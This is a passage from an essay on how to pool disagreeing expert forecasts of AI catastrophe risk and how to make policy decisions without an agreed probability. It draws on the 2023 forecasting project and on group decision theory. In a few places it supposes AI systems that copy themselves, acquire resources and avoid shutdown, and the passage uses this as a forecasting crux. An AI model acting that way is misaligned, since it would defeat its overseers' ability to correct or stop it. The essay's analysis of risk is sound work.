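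A more practical problem is that forecasters may already have allowed for being wrong. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that her own view is right and the risk is 40%, and a 50% chance that Ben is right and it is 0.12%. Her forecast is then about 20%. A reader who finds the two views equally likely should also say 20%, but an equally weighted linear pool of Ana's and Ben's stated forecasts gives about 10%, because it counts Ben's view twice. Organizers could avoid this by asking people what they would forecast if they were certain of their own view. The 2023 participants had listened to the other side for weeks, so their forecasts may include some of this hedging.

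The weights also need to be probabilities of claims that can be true or false. "Ana is right" might mean, for example, that powerful AI systems will tend to develop goals that conflict with human survival. If Ana and Ben differ only in temperament and can't name such a claim, it is unclear what a 50% weight would be the probability of.

### Different readings of the same evidence

Ana and Ben might also disagree about what the evidence means. If Ana thinks an incident is three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and Ben thinks it is equally likely in both, averaging their forecasts doesn't help the reader judge who is right.

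In the supra-Bayesian approach, the reader treats the forecasts themselves as evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues trace the idea to the statistician Robert Winkler and to the decision analyst Peter Morris, who wrote in 1974 that "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information." Dennis Lindley and others later developed similar models. The reader starts with their own odds and calculates

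new odds = prior odds × P(these forecasts, given catastrophe) / P(these forecasts, given no catastrophe).

A forecast, high or low, is informative only to the extent that it depends on the truth. Someone who would say 20% whether or not AI was dangerous gives the reader no information.

Suppose the reader starts at 2% and treats Ana's and Ben's forecasts as independent given the outcome. If Ana's forecast depends strongly on the truth, the reader might think she has a 90% chance of saying 20% if a catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance if it isn't. If her forecast depends only weakly on the truth, those chances might be 90% and 80%. For Ben's forecast of 0.12%, the two chances in each pair are reversed.

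| Whose forecast depends strongly on the truth | Likelihood ratio from Ana | Likelihood ratio from Ben | Reader's new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.0% |
| Ana's only | 3 | 0.9 | 5.2% |
| Ben's only | 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.8% |
| Both | 3 | 0.33 | 2.0% |

The organizers of the 2023 project chose participants because they expected high or low forecasts from them. They could probably have found 11 of each whether or not AI was dangerous, so the starting forecasts have likelihood ratios close to one. Changes in the forecasts during the project are probably better evidence, because the organizers didn't select for them.

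In principle, this approach can handle any kind of disagreement, but it requires a probability for every possible set of forecasts, both in worlds where the catastrophe happens and in worlds where it doesn't. Nobody has these probabilities. If 22 people each choose one of ten ranges, there are 10²² possible sets. Past records can help estimate the probabilities for weather forecasters, but there are no past AI catastrophes. Dietrich and List add that it is unclear how a group could agree on such a model even if someone proposed one.

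*Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's 1974 paper, offers a shortcut. It proves that when a single well-calibrated expert estimates a continuous quantity, the decision maker should multiply their own probabilities by the expert's. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* argues that Morris's multiplicative rule can't represent overlap between what the decision maker and the expert know. Allowing for the overlap brings back the difficult calculation that the rule was meant to avoid.

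In Weatherson's models, the reader would adopt either expert's forecast on hearing it alone, and neither expert knows the other's forecast. If they did, they would agree, by Aumann's theorem. Weatherson calls the case where experts know each other's views and still disagree the biggest open question in the area, and suspects that a rational reader could not be disposed to defer to both. The 2023 groups knew each other's views and still disagreed. A reader who would have accepted 20% from Ana alone and 0.12% from Ben alone has to reconsider at least one of those forecasts.

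### Forecasters who share sources

People who read the same sources and defer to the same experts don't provide independent evidence. Suppose six people start at 1% and each arrives at 5%. If their evidence is independent, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives a pooled estimate of 99.5%, but if they all relied on the same book, the pooled estimate is 5%.

When forecasters share some of their evidence, Satopää and colleagues' model includes the factor N/(1 + (N − 1)λ), where N is the number of forecasters and λ is the share of evidence that any two of them have in common. This factor serves as a rough count of independent forecasters, and it has the same form as the effective number of questions used to judge the XPT's track records.

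| Evidence shared by any two people | Effective number of forecasters | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 4 | 88% |
| 25% | 2.7 | 45% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 15% |
| All | 1 | 5% |

Adding forecasters helps very little when their evidence largely overlaps. If any two forecasters share half their evidence, even a thousand of them provide less information than two independent ones.

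A practical remedy is to sort forecasters into clusters, pool the forecasts within each cluster, and then treat each cluster as one forecaster. Forecasters in the same cluster share most of their evidence, so the median or the logarithmic pool is reasonable there. The rule for combining the clusters depends on why they disagree.

Clustering also changes averages. Suppose nine people from one community say 20% and one outsider says 0.12%.

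| Weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Each person counts equally | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| Each cluster counts equally | 10.1% | 1.7% |

For the XPT, by contrast, weighting the groups equally instead of by size raises the pooled estimate, because there were about three times as many superforecasters as AI experts. The median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool of these medians rises from 3.4% to 5.2%, and the linear pool rises from 4.6% to 7.1%.

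How to group forecasters into clusters is a judgment call, and it can matter as much as the choice of pooling rule. If the nine people at 20% are two separate communities, there are three clusters instead of two, and the logarithmic pool rises from 1.7% to 4.0%.

One way to sort forecasters into clusters is to ask them whose change of mind would change theirs. In 2023 the skeptics would have learned most from superforecasters and the concerned group from alignment researchers, which suggests two clusters. The four AI models behind AIRO should count as at most one cluster, and it should not be treated as fully separate from the LEAP experts, because the models may have read their forecasts.

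### Which cause fits the AI forecasts

Different priors on shared evidence seem to explain the 2023 disagreement best. Private evidence can't explain much of it, because the forecasts hardly moved after participants had shared evidence for weeks. Participants surely also read the evidence differently, but their answers to the best shared crux suggest this isn't the main cause. If an evaluator found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold. Most of the concerned participants expected a much smaller proportional change in their own. If the skeptics were at 0.12% mainly because they discount alarming evidence, we would expect their forecasts to rise proportionally less than those of the concerned participants.

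On this view, a reader should treat the two sides as two clusters and combine their forecasts with a linear pool, without extremizing. The reader should weight each side by their confidence in its view of AI, not by how many people hold it. The pooled estimate is only as reliable as these weights. Equal confidence gives about 10%, and three times as much confidence in the skeptics gives about 5%.

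Private evidence is a more serious possibility for the XPT, where the gap was smaller and sharing evidence was harder. Correcting for it may make little difference, depending on the prior. With a common prior of 1%, treating the groups' extinction forecasts of 3% and 0.38% as fully independent evidence raises the logarithmic pool from 1.07% to only 1.15%, because the two groups' evidence points in opposite directions and nearly cancels out. With a prior of 0.1%, the same correction would raise the pool to 10.5%.

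The strongest argument against blaming priors is that a forecast doesn't show how much came from the prior. Ana and Ben could have started with the same odds and then seen five events that Ana considered each three times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one, and that Ben considered uninformative. Her odds would now be 243 times his, slightly more than the actual gap of about 208. The participants' answers about one future event can't rule this out, because the disputed evidence may be something else, such as past failures to control AI systems or the history of other technologies. The XPT superforecaster who gave Toby Ord's estimates no weight was disagreeing about this sort of evidence.

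If that is what happened, the linear pool is still usable, but its weights should depend on how well each side's way of reading evidence has predicted later events, such as how AI systems behave when developers give them more freedom, rather than on the reader's general confidence in each side. The XPT's four resolved AI questions help little in setting these weights because they tested forecasts of what AI systems can do, not of how they behave.

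| Cause of disagreement | Defensible rule | Sign that the rule is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Private evidence, common prior | Multiply the prior odds by each cluster's likelihood ratio, or extremize from the prior | Forecasts stay apart after people share their evidence, or nobody can agree on the prior |
| Different priors, shared evidence | Linear pool, weighted by the reader's confidence in each view | Forecasters have already hedged toward each other, or nobody can state what being right would mean |
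| Different readings of the evidence | Treat the forecasts as data and try several assumptions about how far they depend on the truth | The answer changes greatly with assumptions that nobody can check |
| Shared sources or deference, alongside any of these | Pool within clusters first | The answer changes greatly when one cluster is split in two |

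## Deciding without an agreed probability

A reader needs to choose between the 1.70% and 10.06% forecasts only if they would lead to different decisions.

### When the disagreement changes the decision

Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of AI catastrophe by a tenth. Someone who puts the risk at p should accept any cost up to p/10 of the loss that a catastrophe would cause. Ben, who puts the risk at 0.12%, should accept a cost of up to 0.012% of that loss, and Ana, who puts it at 20%, should accept up to 2%. Both would want the measure if it cost less than 0.012% of the loss and reject it if it cost more than 2%, so their disagreement matters only for costs in between.

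To put these limits in dollars, we can use the value that US policymakers place on a life, which is about $10 million according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

| Forecast | Risk | Highest acceptable cost, as a share of the loss | Highest acceptable cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.12% | 0.012% | $1,200 |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.70% | 0.17% | $17,000 |
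| Linear pool | 10.06% | 1.0% | $101,000 |
| Ana | 20% | 2% | $200,000 |

The choice of pool matters only for measures that cost between 0.17% and 1.0% of the loss, which are worth taking under the linear pool but not under the logarithmic pool.

Even Ben's limit of $1,200 a person is high, at about $400 billion for the United States. That total is an overestimate, because many people alive today will have died of other causes by 2100. Ana's limit is more than two years of economic output per person, so she would reject hardly any real policy because of its cost.

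The limits also depend on the value placed on a life. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At that rate, Ben's 0.012 percentage points are worth 0.16% of a year's GDP, or about $140 a person. Neither calculation counts future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even without special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

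Some of the 2023 skeptics also thought the dispute over numbers mattered little for policy. Rosenberg and colleagues quote one who saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, because both were "too damn high". That holds for cheap measures. If a measure cuts the risk by a tenth, people at 1% and 25% should both accept costs up to 0.1% of the loss. Between 0.1% and 2.5%, only people at 25% should accept.

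The disagreement matters more for deciding how much to spend. Suppose each doubling of a safety budget removes the same additional share of the risk. The best budget is then proportional to the risk, so Ana would always choose a budget 167 times as large as Ben's.

People may also disagree about how well a measure works. Ana might think that a safety rule would fail against a system much smarter than its overseers and would remove only 1% of the risk. Ben might think that the same rule would remove half of it. Ana would then accept a cost of up to 0.2% of the loss, and Ben up to 0.06%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 167, but the highest costs they would accept differ by a factor of about three.

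Some critics don't want governments to use these forecasts at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such estimates are speculation presented as measurement. They favor policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. But a government that ignores the forecasts still makes an implicit assumption about the size of the risk. If it rejects a measure that would cut the risk by a tenth and cost 0.05% of the loss from a catastrophe, its decision makes sense only if the risk is below 0.5%.

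### How averaging can overrule everyone

So far, Ana and Ben have disagreed only about the risk. If they also want different things, a group could average their probabilities, average their values, and choose the option with the highest expected value. But the group may then reject an option that every member prefers.

Suppose a government is considering a licensing law for advanced AI, and the law might slow development a lot or hardly at all. Ana wants development slowed, but thinks a weak law would be worse than none because it would falsely reassure people. Ben wants development to continue, but would welcome a weak law because it would replace differing local rules. Each gives having no law a score of zero and scores the other outcomes relative to it.

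| | Value if the law slows AI | Value if it does not | Chance that it slows AI | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | −6 | 80% | +2 |
| Ben | −6 | +4 | 20% | +2 |
| Average, then multiply | −1 | −1 | 50% | −1 |

Ana and Ben both want the law, Ana because she expects it to slow AI and Ben because he expects it not to. Averaging their probabilities and values separately ignores this link between what people want and what they expect, so the law scores −1 even though the mean of their own expected values is +2. In general, the mean of two people's expected values exceeds the result from the averages by (p₁ − p₂) × (d₁ − d₂)/4, where p is a person's probability that the law slows AI and d is how much better that outcome is for them than a weak law. Here the probabilities differ by 0.6 and d is +10 for Ana and −10 for Ben, so the difference is 0.6 × 20/4 = 3. It would be zero if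 Ana and Ben had the same p or the same d.

No cleverer formula avoids the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, set four conditions:

- the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs;
- the group's values depend only on its members' values;
- when all members have the same beliefs, the group has them too;
- the group never chooses an option if all its members prefer another.

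They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one member. In the licensing example, the group would have to adopt Ana's values as well as her beliefs, because the averaged value is −1 whatever the law does.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved similar results for people who satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. If the group must satisfy the same axioms and must strictly prefer whatever every member strictly prefers, one member dictates the group's beliefs or values. Under a stronger version of the unanimity condition, no solution exists. Both results assume technical conditions, chiefly that members' beliefs and values differ enough. The group therefore has to give up either its own consistency or its respect for unanimous preferences.

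A group could keep unanimity by adding up the expected values its members calculate from their own beliefs. It would then pass the licensing law with a total of +4. But the group would not be acting on any single probability, and it would also approve any bet that both sides expect to win.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Philippe Mongin thought that the group should give up the unanimity condition, because some unanimous preferences deserve no weight. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a small, poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to its richer neighbor. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods and people. The rest want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at least one side is wrong about what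 it will do.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that someone deciding for the group needs reasons and can get them only from its members. When the members' reasons contradict each other, their agreement on the conclusion is not a further reason. The citizens' agreement therefore doesn't settle whether to build the bridge, though the bridge may still be a good idea.

Someone who asks a panel only for its recommendation can't detect this. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* describes an insurer who doesn't know how to elicit experts' probabilities, so asks them only to rank insurance policies. A government is in the same position if it asks its advisers whether to license AI but not what they expect the license to do.

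### Which agreements should count

One response is to respect unanimity only where beliefs do not conflict. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two men who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both expect to gain, but only because their beliefs conflict. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require society to follow a unanimous preference only when its members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They proved that society meets this requirement exactly when its probabilities and its values are each a weighted combination of its members'. Under this weaker requirement, averaging is consistent again, and the group may reject the licensing law.

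But people can also agree on a probability for opposite reasons. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 50% chance that testers will declare an AI system dangerous, Ana because she thinks the system is dangerous and Ben because he thinks the testers are biased. Under the 2004 condition, their agreement would count as sound. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, calls such cases "indirectly spurious".

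People who agree on a probability may also have private evidence that, if shared, would change their forecasts. In Mongin's example, two people each draw a ball from an urn and forecast whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. If 10% of the balls are white and both people draw a white one, both say 10%, although the total is two, which is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that in such cases the 2004 condition can force society to follow preferences that everyone would drop after sharing what they know. Mongin notes that the problem disappears in the urn case once the two hear each other's answers. It should therefore matter little for the 2023 groups, who had eight weeks to share their evidence.

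A third problem is that the linear pool doesn't update consistently when its weights are fixed. Dietrich proved that a group can both maximize expected value and update by Bayes' rule only if it averages its members' values arithmetically and their probabilities geometrically. The result assumes that the group responds smoothly to its members, that it respects unanimity at least when they share all their beliefs, and that the number of possible states isn't exactly two. In Dietrich's version of the duel, a group using either average of probabilities initially rejects the duel, overruling both men. The men then learn that neither has a superior weapon. A group that arithmetically averages their updated probabilities still rejects the duel, although it would have accepted if it had updated its own earlier beliefs.

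Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a less demanding test. A unanimous preference counts if everyone would still have it under some single shared belief, even one that nobody actually holds. In their example, a computer scientist is 90% sure that her start-up will earn $10 million but can't risk the $1 million it needs. An investor who gives it a 30% chance pays the $1 million in return for half the profit. The deal makes sense for both of them at any probability from 30% to 90%.

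The licensing law fails this test. Ana wants it only if the chance that it slows AI is above 60%, and Ben wants it only if that chance is below 40%. The safety measure passes when it costs less than 0.012% of the loss, because Ana would want it even if she accepted Ben's forecast. Applying the test requires knowing Ana's and Ben's values, but not their beliefs. It can't determine whether to adopt a measure that Ana wants and Ben doesn't, so it doesn't help in the range where their disagreement matters.

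These tests could be too strict for politics, where people often cooperate without sharing reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends that people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term risks reach an "incompletely theorized agreement". The term comes from constitutional law and means that people agree on what to do while leaving their deeper disagreements unresolved.

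Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* contains a real agreement of this sort. Kokotajlo, Lifland and some of their co-authors expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the other two, Narayanan and Kapoor, expected gradual growth like that brought by electricity. They all supported independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They described many of their shared proposals as sensible in any future, so the agreement doesn't depend on either forecast being correct. We can check whether an agreement is spurious by asking each side whether it would still support the policy if the other side's forecast were correct.

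### Testing a choice under every belief

A more general method is to evaluate each option under every reasonable belief. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) begins with a bet between two economists about whether a pillow contains natural down. Each is 90% sure of being right. The loser will pay the winner $100, but to settle the bet they have to cut open the pillow, which the winner will replace for $50. Each expects to gain $35, even though together they are certain to lose $50.

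Brunnermeier and colleagues call an option belief-neutral inferior if its total expected value is no higher than the alternative's under every weighted average of the people's beliefs, and lower under at least one. The licensing law is inferior to no law, because its total value to Ana and Ben is −2 whether or not it slows AI. (This assumes that a point on Ana's scale is worth as much as a point on Ben's.)

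The method often gives no verdict. A safety measure that costs 0.5% of the loss is worthwhile at Ana's forecast and wasteful at Ben's, so neither adopting nor rejecting it passes. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise a planner not to intervene in such cases. For AI, this means that no disputed measure is adopted, which is the outcome Ben prefers. If the same measure were already in force and someone proposed to repeal it, the same advice would leave it in place, which is the outcome Ana prefers. Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume that the planner knows some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence, and they don't consider disagreement that comes from different priors. That assumption is doubtful for the 2023 disagreement, where different priors seem to be the main cause.

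### Credal sets and worst-case rules

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. For Ana and Ben, it could contain every probability of catastrophe from 0.12% to 20%. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) describes a society whose set contains only weighted averages of its members' priors. The society therefore preserves whatever its members agree on and is no more uncertain than their disagreement requires. However, if all the members are wrong in the same direction, the set does not contain the correct probability.

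The set doesn't necessarily shrink as evidence arrives. After Ana and Ben see evidence they agree is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't, the set runs from 0.6% to 55.6%. Using sets also doesn't remove the conflict between group rationality and unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that even when everyone has the same set of priors, a version of the unanimity principle is incompatible with respecting people's tastes.

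A group using a credal set also needs a decision rule. A cautious group could choose the option with the best expected result under the least favorable probability in the set. Without the safety measure, the worst expected loss is Ana's 20% of the total. With it, the worst is 18% plus the cost of the measure. The group should therefore adopt the measure if it costs less than 2% of the total loss, which is also Ana's limit. Ben's forecast doesn't affect the decision, however many people share it.

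The main objection to worst-case rules is that the most extreme forecaster decides the result. Among the 22 participants of 2023, the highest final forecast was 55%, which would raise the limit to 5.5%. A newcomer who said 99% would raise it to 9.9%. The organizers could exclude extreme forecasts, but choosing whom to exclude is as contentious as choosing weights for a pool.

Worst-case rules don't always lead to caution about AI, either. Suppose a third forecaster, Carl, thinks the safety measure would drive development to more reckless companies and raise the risk from 15% to 30%. The worst case without the measure is still Ana's 20%, but the worst case with it is Carl's 30%, so the group would reject the measure even if it were free.

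Requiring a measure to be justified under every forecast has the opposite fault, because the person with the lowest forecast then decides. The lowest final forecast in 2023 was 0.0001%. At that probability, a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth would be justified only if it cost no more than about $1 a person.

Another rule minimizes the largest possible regret, where regret is the amount by which a choice falls short of the best choice under a given forecast. If the measure costs c, as a share of the loss, adopting it wastes at most c − 0.012%, if Ben is right. Rejecting it forgoes at most 2% − c, if Ana is right. The two are equal when c is 1.006%, so the group should accept no higher cost. The equally weighted linear pool gives the same limit, but only because there are two forecasters. In a larger group, the regret rule still depends only on the highest and lowest forecasts.

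| Rule | Highest cost it allows, as a share of the loss | Whose forecasts determine the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt only if every forecast supports it | 0.012% | The lowest forecaster's |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.17% | Everyone's, on the odds scale |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1.0% | Everyone's, though high forecasts matter most |
| Smallest possible regret | 1.0% | The highest and lowest forecasters' |
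| Best worst case | 2% | The highest forecaster's |

A worst-case rule makes sense when a group has good reason to consider every forecast in the set credible but no basis for weighting them. When the group has even rough weights, the linear pool makes better use of the group's knowledge and does not let one person set the limit.

### What an honest report contains

The best rule depends on the decision, so people who publish forecasts should give readers enough information to apply their own. A single pooled figure isn't enough, because a reader who sees only 10.06% can't tell whether everyone said about 10% or half the panel said 20% and the other half almost 0%. In the first case the whole panel would support a measure that costs 0.5% of the loss, but in the second only half would.

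Organizers should therefore first publish the whole distribution of forecasts, including how many people answered zero. They should then describe the clusters, giving their sizes and how they were recruited. For 2023, this would mean reporting the skeptics' median and range separately from the concerned group's. If the organizers also publish a pooled figure, they should name the rule and the weights and show the result under another reasonable rule.

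The report also needs an exact definition of the event, because the definition affects both the probability and the loss. The median skeptic gave a probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe but 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity. If a measure would cut either risk by a tenth, the most the skeptic could justify spending on it, as a share of the loss, is about eight times higher for the second event, though the loss itself may be smaller.

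Forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress, such as those from LEAP, let readers use their own views about the pace of development, which can also affect which measures are worth taking. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI under rapid progress, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress. A government that expects slow progress therefore has more reason to favor general preparations, such as food reserves, that would also help in a war or a pandemic.

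Finally, the report should list the questions that divide the groups and how each group's forecast would change with the answers. LEAP's respondents, for example, agreed that faster progress raises the risk but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. A policymaker can influence whether governments act in time by deciding in advance which incidents will trigger which restrictions.

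Such commitments can also win support that an immediate measure would not. In 2023, the median skeptic would have raised their estimate to 1% if an evaluator had found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. For a measure that cuts the risk by a tenth, the highest cost the skeptic would accept would then rise from 0.01% of the loss to 0.1%. A skeptic who now rejects such a measure because it costs 0.05% of the loss could therefore commit to adopting it if the evaluator makes that finding. The concerned side would prefer to act at once, since the warning might come too late, but should still prefer this commitment to nothing. The commitment works only if both sides trust the evaluator, and some of the skeptics had doubts.
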